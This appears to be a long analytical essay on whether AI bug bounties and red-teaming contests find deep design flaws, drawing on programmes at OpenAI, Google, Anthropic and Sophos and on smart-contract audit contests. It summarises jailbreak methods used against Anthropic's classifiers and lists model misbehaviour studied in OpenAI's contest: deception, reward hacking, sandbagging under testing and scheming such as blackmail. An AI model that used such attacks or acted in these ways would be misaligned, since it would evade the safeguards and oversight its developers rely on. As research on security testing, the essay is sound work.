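Competition removes most of the expected payout from looking for easy bugs but little of the payout from looking for hard ones, because rivals seldom find them. This is a good reply to critics of the first-reporter rule, which may even push skilled researchers towards harder problems, where they have fewer competitors. A researcher can still lose 120 hours of work to a duplicate, but this should happen less often with hard bugs than with easy ones. The bigger obstacles to deep work are probably the hours it takes and the doubt about whether the company will accept the result.

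Companies also have a good reason to pay only the first person who reports a fault. If they paid everyone, a finder could tell ten friends, and the company would owe eleven bounties for the same fault.

Critics could also point to programmes that receive fewer reports as they age. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) cites earlier research that found this decline at many organisations, even though higher rewards were associated with more reports. Perhaps hunters leave once the easy bugs are gone. But reports would also decline if a company had fixed most of its flaws, including deep ones, so the trend alone doesn't favour either explanation.

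### Proof and a discrete fix

The critics' best quotation comes from OpenAI, which said when it launched its bounty in April 2023 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported the launch. The bounty's rules also promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. A report that led OpenAI to rethink a product's design without changing either would not clearly qualify.

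The Safety bounty of 2026 covers much more, but it keeps part of this principle. OpenAI says the programme exists to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The remedy for the shop's rule that staff review only refunds above $200 (d) might be to review a sample of smaller refunds, or every customer who gets several. A triage analyst could reasonably call that a bug fix or a product improvement, and the researcher can't know which the analyst will choose before doing the work.

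OpenAI said it excluded these issues in 2023 because they often need substantial research and a broader approach. It directed reports of them to a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. This division is sensible because an engineer needs to know what to change, and a company that pays per fault needs to know when it has fixed one. Otherwise it may keep paying for new versions of a weakness it already understands but can't quickly remove.

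Piao and colleagues think such statements suggest that AI companies are shipping products they acknowledge they can never fix, or at least not directly. They compare this with an older habit of the software industry, which the security researcher Ross Anderson summarised as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Their criticism could be right even if OpenAI is also right about what suits a bounty, because a fault that doesn't suit one may still be serious. Outsiders have little reason to spend weeks on such a fault if they can only report it through an unpaid form.

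The 2026 rule still leaves room for design flaws with an obvious remedy, such as the shop's limit per message (c). The critics can therefore claim only that the rule works against flaws whose remedy an outsider can't specify or whose remedy is a different product.

A researcher may also see that a design is dangerous without having permission to demonstrate the damage. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported leaked private keys, but its reports were closed as "informative", without a bounty. According to Oyama and colleagues, triage staff had demanded proof of exploitation that would have amounted to an active attack. OpenAI's rules require researchers to stop testing as soon as a vulnerability exposes other people's data.

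Companies ask for proof because unproven reports have become easy to write. Bugcrowd reported a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks, and curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Oyama and colleagues used their model to test whether stricter rules help the company. Proof requirements, deposits and submission limits burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never submit anything.

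In the model's main example, higher costs of taking part reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If triage costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by about 9%, because attackers find more of the severe bugs first. With a moderate triage burden, the increase nearly disappears, and with a heavy enough burden, total costs fall. The more a company would lose from a breach, the heavier the triage burden must be before its costs fall.

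These results depend on an assumed link between search effort and the number of reports, so the exact figures mean little outside the model. They suggest that requiring easily checked reports can be reasonable for a small team overwhelmed by bad ones, but can be a mistake for a large company with a lot to lose. The largest AI companies seem closer to the second case, although they also receive many reports.

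### The EA Forum critique

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the programs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "too narrow in scope and ambition". It argues that companies should pay for almost any vulnerability that could cause substantial harm and can't reasonably be blamed on user error. At a minimum, this would include substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, prompt injections, agents that harm their users, and harmful scheming by a model, such as blackmail.

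It also objects to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time, arguing that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak and that rare failures also have research value. The terrorist example doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% rule to third-party prompt injections and excludes jailbreaks from the programme altogether. The objection is stronger for an injection that an attacker can send to thousands of people.

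The rule may also be less strict in practice, because the post quotes a further condition under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. It's unclear how triage staff combine the two rules. A company has some reason to set a threshold, because an attack that rarely works takes many attempts to reproduce. Software can make those attempts automatically for a simple chat, but an agent that browses websites and uses several accounts takes longer to test. A reasonable compromise would be to accept lower success rates when the researcher supplies a full record of attempts and the potential harm is large.

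When the post appeared, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Other possibilities are that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. According to the post, the programme started in July 2025, but OpenAI announced it publicly only in March 2026, so lack of awareness could explain much of the low count. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports were rejected and what they contained.

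The post's most useful proposal is for companies to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. In the invented example above, these would help the researcher estimate her chance of payment before spending 120 hours. Publishing them would take some staff time, and the company would have to withhold details that attackers could use. The post also proposes an easier way into private programmes for people without a track record, and internal studies of whether these bounties help at all.

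### Rules that outsiders cannot see

In McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), McGraw objects that people try known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure. "You cannot pen test your way to security", he says. He was talking about penetration tests and red teaming, but most bounty hunters have the same black-box access or less. His objection would remain even if companies paid generously and accepted every valid report.

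The institute's 2024 analysis of large language models listed 81 risks. Of these, 23 lie inside what McGraw calls the black box, the part the developer controls, which includes choosing and cleaning the training data and later fine-tuning the model. He told the security news site Decipher that customers have to accept whatever risk decisions the developer made there. He wants regulators to make developers disclose more of what is inside, like the ingredients on a can of food.

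McGraw's alternative to outside testing is architectural risk analysis, which examines a system's design for ways it could fail. His slides divide it into a check against known attacks, a search for attacks specific to the system, and a review of the other software it depends on. The second part is meant to expose invalid assumptions. An analyst who reads the shop's policy would see the $200 limit per message and ask why anyone thought it was enough. The shop might have assumed one message per order. An outsider has to try several refunds and guess whether the shop intended to allow them.

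The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when people concentrated on penetration testing and on buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. The field later added code analysis, architectural risk analysis and standards for how companies develop software. The institute thinks most people in AI security are still talking about prompt injection and red teaming. This is a historical analogy, and neither the interviews nor the newsletter includes a count of the design flaws that outside testers missed. But penetration testing remained in use as the field added other methods. McGraw's slides list it alongside code review and architectural analysis, and he argues against relying on it alone.

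Security researchers at the DEF CON hacker conference doubted public tests for a different reason. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, they reported that public red teaming of a model was impossible because the documentation of what models should do was fragmented. If the developer has never clearly written down the intended behaviour, seeing the code or the weights won't fully solve the problem either, because someone has to decide what the rule is before anyone can report a breach of it.

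Outsiders can still recognise some bad results without seeing the rules, such as $1,000 in refunds on a $250 order, but they have no such clue to the gap in the staff's reviews (d). McGraw's argument is therefore strongest for faults in hidden procedures, and against the claim that few bounty reports show a sound design. It is weaker against a company that uses a bounty alongside other tests, as OpenAI said it did in its 2023 rules.

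## The case that bounties can reach design flaws

In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos, which has run a public bounty since 2017, says that some reports teach its engineers about weaknesses in a design. (Mythos is an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities.) Sophos concedes to critics that some hunters prefer easy faults they can report in bulk, and says companies should set their rewards to encourage deeper work.

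Defenders of bounties argue that a large and varied crowd finds what a small team misses, that a chain of faults can reveal a bad design, and that one report can lead a company to a whole class of faults. They also think a company can get deeper work by asking for it, which is the easiest claim to test because several companies have tried.

### Many testers, chains and root causes

Longpre and colleagues argue that outside reporters bring independence, new approaches and a wider range of expertise. Developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in ways nobody planned for.

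A hypothetical example shows how much a crowd could help. If five employees each have a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the team has a 23% chance. If 200 outsiders each have a 1% chance, the crowd has an 87% chance, provided they search independently. But if the outsiders fall into ten groups whose members all try the same things, they are equivalent to ten searchers, and their chance drops below 10%. Variety therefore matters much more than headcount, and hunters' widespread use of AI tools is a concern because it may lead them to try the same things. If outsiders have no chance of seeing a fault, a bigger crowd won't help.

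Chains of faults are the defenders' best answer to McGraw's point about hidden rules. Suppose a researcher shows that a stranger's email can make the shop's agent pay five refunds on one order. Her report combines the steerable agent (b) with the limit per message (c). The shop could just filter suspicious emails, but it should also ask how $1,000 went out without anyone noticing. By asking, it would find the rule that staff review only refunds above $200 (d), which the researcher has never seen. If she had reported only the steerable agent, the shop might never have asked.

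A report can also lead to a deeper repair than the company's first fix. In May 2020, the German security firm Code White reported a database-injection fault in Sophos' firewall. Sophos began sending out a fix the next day. Eleven days later, Code White reported a possible way around it, and Sophos then switched off the exposed feature, which had let people release quarantined emails without logging in.

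Hunters may also look for other bugs of the same kind. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that hunters now find one way around an authorisation check, then use AI to look for the same gap across the customer's other systems. This example comes from ordinary software, where a root cause is often easier to fix than in a model.

A high maximum reward alone hasn't brought Sophos many deep findings. In 2025 it offered up to $80,000 for faults in its Windows security product. It received seven valid reports and paid $9,600 in total, with no reward above $2,000. Its largest reward for any of its three main targets that year was $8,000, for another database injection. Perhaps the products had few serious faults left, or few people thought the top prize was worth the search. Sophos says faults in its firewall have become harder to exploit and more often have to be chained together, which it takes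 as a sign that the basics have improved.

### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic defined its target much more precisely. The first round tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour. Participants knew the system's architecture. For most of the programme, they could also see which of their answers had passed and try once more.

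To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine succeeded on more than six questions. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the software around the model kept sending up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter flagged an answer. This was an implementation bug, but it was in how two components worked together, so testing the filter alone would not have revealed it.

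Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading instead. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or got very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was probably the system's weakest part. Anthropic paid by score, so this is roughly what the critics would predict.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show concerning gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial success in this round, so it spent $95,000 without receiving a universal jailbreak. In later rounds it reduced the rewards for partial success and raised those for universal jailbreaks.

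In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants passed at least one question and together spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. This fits the claim that a bigger crowd finds more, but the questions had also changed since the first round, and an automatic grader now gave participants much quicker feedback.

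The clearest design change came later. The original system had one filter for requests and another that checked answers without access to the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that got past this system. One scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and the other disguised the answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The second type exposed a design flaw, because a filter that checks only answers can't detect a harmful one whose meaning depends on the request.

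Anthropic had partly foreseen this problem and trained the first request filter to block attempts to set up coded replies. When that proved insufficient, the company replaced it with a filter that reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. Defenders hope for this kind of repair, but it's unclear how much the bounty contributed to it. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the discovery to "additional testing" and also thank British and American government institutes for testing versions of the system. Still, successful participants in the February demonstration had already used disguised answers, so the bounty probably helped.

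The new filter cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic then built cheaper versions in which a light first check passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. Bounty participants attacked each version, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Anthropic counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions:

| System | Test queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks per million queries |
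|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on a small number of high-risk attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce three or four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards along the way.

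The only attack that got every question answered against the single exchange filter took a self-reported 100 hours to find. That is close to the 120 hours in the invented example of a search for a design flaw, so a bounty can attract this much work when the target is clear and the top reward is large.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated how strong this version was.

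Critics can also reply that a universal jailbreak tests one safeguard, not the whole product. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves open how the filters would perform elsewhere. Even a perfect result wouldn't show what an agent may spend, whose data it may read or whether staff check its work. The refund agent could have a flawless filter for questions about weapons and still have all four faults. Participants found the delivery fault because they were attacking a running system, but they had little reason to report faults that didn't help them get the chatbot to answer the questions.

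I think this reply is right about coverage, but it doesn't refute the defenders' narrower claim. Anthropic asked for a difficult kind of attack on one safeguard and received some, and similar testing led it to change the safeguard's design.

### OpenAI's open-model challenge

Companies have also asked outsiders to report patterns of behaviour. In July 2021, Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could identify biases in its image-cropping algorithm, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). The paper supports such bounties but warns that developers are still responsible for finding biases and vulnerabilities, and should put more resources into doing so before release.

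OpenAI took a much broader approach in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported faults in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Each entrant could submit up to five distinct issues with a detailed, reproducible report, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

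Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, lists the behaviours OpenAI was looking for in its red-teaming contest, including deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really solving it) and sandbagging (deliberately performing worse on a test). OpenAI justified the contest with the diversity argument, saying that the search for subtle or hidden faults benefits from "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles".

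The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a German research centre. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, says the judges placed its project in the top ten. Fewer than 2% of entries could reach the top ten, and the prize fund averaged roughly $800 per entry, so many entrants probably cared about more than the money.

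At least some entries went well beyond separate bugs. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant who writes as ndurner, describes a project by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who found that gpt-oss-20b could treat invented policy reasoning in a user's message as its own. They examined the model's internal activity, which was possible only because OpenAI had published the weights, and showed that it processed the two kinds of text in similar ways. This looks like a design flaw, and probably not a quirk of gpt-oss-20b, because the attack also worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

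Other entrants studied whole types of failure. Lin, Lu and colleagues used a systematic testing tool and reported several distinct failure modes in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger’s Compliance, and More*. According to *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the judges gave ndurner an honourable mention for work on sandbagging by a model that seems to recognise that it is being tested. These accounts come from successful entrants, so they don't show what a typical entry contained.

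It's also hard to tell what OpenAI did with the findings. When the contest opened, Weedon asked for a report on which risks the company would prioritise and whether the findings would lead to real changes. She pointed out that OpenAI can't withdraw an open model or enforce safeguards on other people's copies. The contest is therefore good evidence that outsiders will look for deep faults if a company asks, but weak evidence that the company will fix them.

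### Audit contests for smart contracts

The best evidence that a crowd can find business logic flaws comes from outside AI. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money under fixed rules. Before launching one, its developers can pay for an audit contest on a platform such as Code4rena, where anyone may read the source code and report faults. Contests usually last three to seven days. Experienced auditors and the developers then judge the reports. The reward for a fault falls as more people report it, so contestants earn most for serious faults that others miss.

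Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), studied 516 bugs. Of these, 462 were high-risk bugs from 113 Code4rena contests with total prizes of $6.7 million, and 54 came from reports of attacks and bounties elsewhere. Remote users could exploit 341 of the contest bugs. Of those, 271 (79.5%, though the study's introduction gives "more than 80%") could not be detected by any of the 37 automated methods the researchers reviewed. The methods date from 2017 to 2022, so the figure doesn't measure what today's AI models would miss.

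A bug that these tools can't find isn't necessarily a design flaw. The largest group consisted of 72 faulty calculations, many of which a programmer could probably correct locally. Three other groups are closer to business logic flaws: unexpected routes to a sensitive operation (25 bugs), processes that interfere with each other (22) and prices that a trader can manipulate (16). Together they make up 23% of the 271 bugs.

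Deus Finance, a lending service, lost $3.1 million through a fault of the last kind. It valued customers' collateral at the current price on an exchange, which a trader could briefly distort to seize another customer's collateral cheaply. The fault was in the lending service's decision to trust that price, as the exchange worked correctly. The fault had remained after at least one audit.

The contest records also support the diversity argument. Just over half of the bugs had only one finder (165 of 306, going by the published percentages). This part of the analysis seems to leave out 35 of the 341 bugs. If a random half of the contestants had stayed away, the others would have missed about a third of the 306. Some of the sole finders may have been lucky rather than unusually skilled, but a smaller crowd would have found fewer bugs either way.

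Zhang and colleagues also showed how old reports can help people find new faults. They turned some recurring types of bug into general patterns, checked other contracts for them, and earned $102,660 in bounties for 15 previously unknown critical bugs.

Reviews before launch still missed expensive faults. Price manipulation accounted for 6% of the contest bugs that tools couldn't find, but 34% of such bugs in the researchers' smaller set of attacks and bounties after launch. Nine rounds of auditing and a mathematical check of the code missed a calculation error at Compound Finance, another lending service, that later cost more than $80 million. But an ordinary bounty paid $560,000 for a bug that several rounds of auditing had missed at a project called Redacted Cartel.

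Newer studies draw on many more contests. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) uses reports from 352 contests, up to October 2024, to study one of the seven types of bug in more detail. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) reports over 450 Code4rena audits and says the prizes strongly encourage contestants to skip bugs that machines can easily detect and look for complex faults in business logic. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar code under different payment rules.

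### What carries over to AI products

AI companies could copy several features of these contests, such as a fixed period, experienced judges and higher pay for rare findings. The most important is probably access to the rules, which most bounty hunters lack. Anthropic provided some of this access by describing the architecture of a safeguard, and OpenAI did so by publishing a model's weights.

The money at stake also makes flaws in smart contracts easier to judge. Code4rena reserves its high-risk grade for bugs that can cause a loss of assets, so contestants know what they have to show. An AI agent that issues refunds or moves money could have a similar test. It would be much harder to agree on the severity of a flaw that makes a model sometimes deceive its user. Smart contracts also behave far more predictably than language models.

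Even these contests don't reward general worries about a design. According to *PoCo* (2025), a valid finding must demonstrate a specific, exploitable issue in the code. Zhang and colleagues also excluded attacks by insiders and attacks that involve anything outside the blockchain, so we can learn little from their results about the human procedures around a system.

A contest limited to the refund agent's code would probably find the refund limit (c) and could easily miss the rule about staff review (d). To give contestants a fair chance of finding both, the shop would have to include the staff instructions in the scope and provide a test copy of the whole refund process, with fake customers and money.

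## What the paid reports show

Records of paid reports could show whether bounties find design flaws or only surface bugs, because a company that pays for a report normally learns what was wrong and decides what to change. Companies publish very little of this information. Google and OpenAI release some counts and totals, two academics have collected several thousand public reports on open-source software, and a team at Google has analysed the company's internal records. None of these sources separates implementation bugs from design flaws, so they provide only indirect evidence.

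### What Google and OpenAI have paid

Google published results from its first year of rewards for generative-AI faults. Google (2025) gives 2024 figures for its Abuse programme, which handled AI reports at the time. Later totals appear in Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* and SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Press reports give OpenAI's totals at various dates: Fortune (2023), eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

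| Programme | Period | Reports | Rewards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, generative AI | Year to October 2024 | Over 140 received | Over $50,000 | Google |
| Google, Abuse | 2024 | Over 250 valid | Over $290,000 | Google |
| Google, AI event for invited researchers | April 2025 | Over 70 filed | Over $400,000 | Google |
| Google, Cloud | 2025 | 1,774 processed | Over $3.5 million | SecurityWeek |
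| OpenAI, Security | First day, April 2023 | 14 found | $1,287.50 on average | Fortune |
| OpenAI, Security | Launch to March 2025 | 209 rewarded | Not given | eWeek |
| OpenAI, Security | Launch to spring 2026 | 417 rewarded | $590.95 on average over the last three months | Quinn |
| OpenAI, Safety | First days, March 2026 | 2 rewarded | $500 on average | Quinn |
| OpenAI, Safety | Later in 2026 | 6 rewarded | $250 on average over the last three months | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |

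Google's first-year total works out to about $357 for each report it received, while OpenAI's averages cover only the reports it rewarded. About one in six of Google's reports, or roughly 23, led a product team to mitigate something. If Google paid only for those, its average reward was over $2,000, more than three times OpenAI's $590.95. Google says the one-in-six rate is similar to the rate across its whole bounty program. But a mitigation could be anything from blocking one more phrase to changing the design.

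An average also doesn't show how the money was distributed. Nineteen rewards of $250 and one of about $7,070 would give OpenAI's average of $590.95, and so would twenty rewards of $590.95 each. The Safety average is more informative because it equals the programme's minimum of $250, so every reward in those three months must have been the minimum. OpenAI apparently paid for no reports that it considered serious.

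OpenAI's Security count reached 209 in roughly the first two years, and Infosecurity Magazine reported 409 a year later, so the monthly rate nearly doubled. OpenAI had raised its top reward fivefold just as that last year began, but it also had more products by then and hunters had better tools, so the higher reward may have had little to do with the increase. The faster growth could equally reflect a rush of easy bugs.

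Google's AI rewards have grown much more, to over $890,000 in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* attributes only $350,000 of this to the separate AI programme that opened in October, so the total probably includes the April event in Tokyo. If so, that event accounted for nearly half of the year's AI rewards, with about 70 reports.

The event paid about $5,700 per report filed, sixteen times the first-year figure. Google chose the participants and may have paid bonuses, so the difference in pay doesn't directly measure how much better the reports were. The difference fits the defenders' claim that a company gets more valuable work by asking skilled people to concentrate on one target.

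The most direct sign that bounty reports lead to deeper repairs comes from Google, which says insights from multiple reports "prompted significant architectural changes in several Google Cloud products". Each report may have described a separate bug, and engineers may have seen the design problem only when they put the reports together. A count of bounties paid for design flaws would miss such cases. Google doesn't say in this statement what it changed or how many reports it took. The example supports the defenders of bounties, but it concerns cloud services in general, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with AI products.

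### Why totals don't measure depth

Most paid reports stay private, and companies choose which ones to publish. A company may prefer to publish faults that it has completely repaired, which would leave out many design flaws. It might also publish its most impressive cases, which would make the programme seem to find deeper flaws than it usually does. Outsiders can't tell which of these biases is larger.

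The paid reports also depend on a programme's rules, because faults it doesn't pay for won't appear in them, even if hunters are good at finding them. Google noted after its programme's first year that many researchers were finding AI faults outside its scope, particularly jailbreaks.

Even a complete list of paid reports with their severities wouldn't show how deep the flaws were, because companies grade severity by impact. Suppose the shop's leaking order page (a) exposes a million customers, while its refund limit per message (c) has cost $750 so far. The shop would probably pay more for the leak, although a programmer can fix it with a single check and fixing the refund limit takes a new business rule. A rise in the average reward could therefore mean that hunters found deeper flaws, or just the same kind of bug in more important places.

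A better record would state the cause of each fault and whether the company changed one line of code, a setting, a business rule or the way two components work together. It would also group reports that led to the same redesign. Triage staff and engineers often already know this, so a company could publish totals for each category without describing any attack.

### Public reports on open-source AI software

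Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, came closer to such a record by collecting 6,427 reports from huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. Huntr has specialised in AI and machine learning since the security company Protect AI bought it in 2023. The researchers compared up to 100 recent public reports from each AI project with older reports on other software, and their results are preliminary.

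The five most common faults in the AI projects made up about a third of the vulnerabilities:

- Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder (11.3%)
- Improper access control (7.6%)
- Denial of service, which makes a system unavailable (5.9%)
- Injection of operating-system commands (5.5%)
- Stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's script and runs it in other visitors' browsers (4.2%)

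These faults are all familiar from ordinary software, as the critics would expect. But huntr covers the tools and libraries around models, where such faults naturally occur, so the list can't show what hunters find in a product like the refund agent. The categories also mix shallow and deep causes. "Improper access control", for example, could mean that a developer forgot one check or that nobody designed a permission system.

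About 72% of the AI vulnerabilities were rated High or Critical. A programme can therefore receive mostly severe faults even when the most common types are decades old, so severity is a poor measure of how deep a fault is.

The largest difference was in repairs. Only 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating had a fix, compared with 99.7% of those in other software. (The accompanying slides list 0.03% of the vulnerabilities in other software as unfixed, which doesn't match.) About half the AI vulnerabilities remained open even though Huntr pays project maintainers for fixes as well as hunters for reports.

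Ayala and Garcia see this as a sign that AI vulnerabilities are more complex to repair. If so, many might be design flaws, but the comparison can't establish that. The AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025 and the others from the two years before, so maintainers had more time to fix the older faults. The platform also changed owners between the two periods, and any change in when it published reports could affect the result. Some AI projects may have had too few people to do the repairs.

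Users of the affected software may not hear about a fault. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a CVE number, 44.4% were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, which many alert systems rely on. Ayala and Garcia partly blame a backlog at the agency that runs the database. The low repair rate is more worrying than the missing entries for anyone who judges a programme by its payouts, because a paid report doesn't protect users until someone acts on it.

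### Google's reward increase of 2024

The best evidence on whether money changes what hunters look for comes from Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for faults in its most important systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. The researchers compared the vulnerabilities reported in the 18 months before the increase with those reported in the six months after it, 957 in all. They also tracked two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

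The total rose by about 13 vulnerabilities a month, or 37%, but a test for a sudden jump in July was inconclusive. The result was clearer for Tier 0, where reports increased by three a month on average and the same test estimated a jump of about 2.3 (p = 0.028). The two comparison programmes showed no significant change for any type of bug.

To measure how strongly hunters responded, the researchers used elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid:

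- Reports of exceptional quality ("high merit") rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, or 211%, while their average reward rose 157%. The elasticity was 211 ÷ 157 ≈ 1.34.
- Bugs of high or critical severity rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, or 55%, while their average reward rose 230%. The elasticity was 55 ÷ 230 ≈ 0.24.

The first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 5.39. The estimate for Tier 0 bugs was 7.24, with a wider interval of 2.20 to 32.44. Still, the pattern may explain why an earlier estimate from HackerOne data showed only a weak response to money. Hunters responded weakly for severe bugs in general, and seem to have responded strongly only for the targets and the kind of report that Google valued most.

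Much of the increase in the best reports came from people who had already taken part in the programme. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hunter: professionals, who go where the pay is best, and incidental hunters, who report what they happen to notice and respond little to higher rewards.

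This supports part of each side's case in the dispute about depth. The critics are right that prices influence what skilled hunters do, at least at the top end, so a company that wants design flaws can probably get more of them by paying more. Hunters also shifted away from Tier 2 bugs, which suggests that some of the extra effort came from elsewhere in the programme.

However, Google paid more based on how important the target was, not how deep the cause was, so a one-line mistake in a Tier 0 system counts as a success in this study even though a serious design flaw in a minor product doesn't. The "high merit" label is closer to what the defenders have in mind, because it often indicates a novel report that engineers can easily act on. But Google's own reviewers assigned that label, so part of the increase could reflect a change in how they used it.

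The study also doesn't show how higher rewards affect reports about AI products, because the Abuse programme, which received those reports in 2024, was one of the two programmes without an increase. The researchers chose to end their main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools became popular for writing bug reports. They couldn't rule out other outside changes, though they found no major ones at competing bounties. OpenAI's reward increase of November 2026 would allow a similar study of AI products, ideally with a record of what OpenAI changed after each report.

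### The flood of AI-generated reports

AI tools have since made reports much easier to produce, and the effect is clearest at curl, a data-transfer program. Over the long term, about 15% of its security reports identified a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell to 5% while the number of reports reached a record, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). If each report takes two hours to check (an invented figure), finding one real vulnerability takes about 13 hours at the 15% rate and 40 hours at the 5% rate. The project tried submission forms, detection of AI-written text and reputation rules without much success, and stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

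After curl ended its bounty, the number of reports didn't fall, and their quality recovered. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Copilot or Culprit?* that the share of curl's reports that were confirmed was back to around 16% by April. By October, curl's maintainer was describing the challenge as "high volume, high quality". Better AI models probably explain much of the recovery. Ending the bounty may also have discouraged people who were sending junk for money, but if so, others must have replaced them, because the total didn't fall.

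Payment seems to have made little difference to the number of reports curl received. Its effect on difficult work is less clear, because a few skilled people could leave without affecting the total. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier comment by curl's maintainer that even lowering the reward makes a project less attractive to some professional researchers.

Other programmes closed or paused too. In March 2026, HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which began in 2013 and rewards people who find faults in shared open-source software. HackerOne said it wanted to rethink the programme's incentives for finding and fixing faults. The database company Turso ended its bounty in May, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* Turso complained that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer.

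The number of submissions has continued to grow. Ng reports that submissions to Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier. A rival, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times its total for the previous December. HackerOne's volume grew 22% in one quarter. Several platforms date the surge to February, when more capable models came out, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

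An increase in AI-involved bug reports doesn't necessarily make them worse. Liu and colleagues analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. AI models labelled the reports, and people checked disagreements. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had decided on, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter.

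Reports were more likely to be valid when people had used AI to reproduce the fault (odds ratio 2.25) or diagnose it (1.42), but not when they had used it only for the writing. Maintainers still rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, the steps or code meant to trigger a fault, compared with 5.1% of others. The researchers then followed their own advice on verification and submitted 53 bugs discovered by AI, and maintainers accepted about 70% of them.

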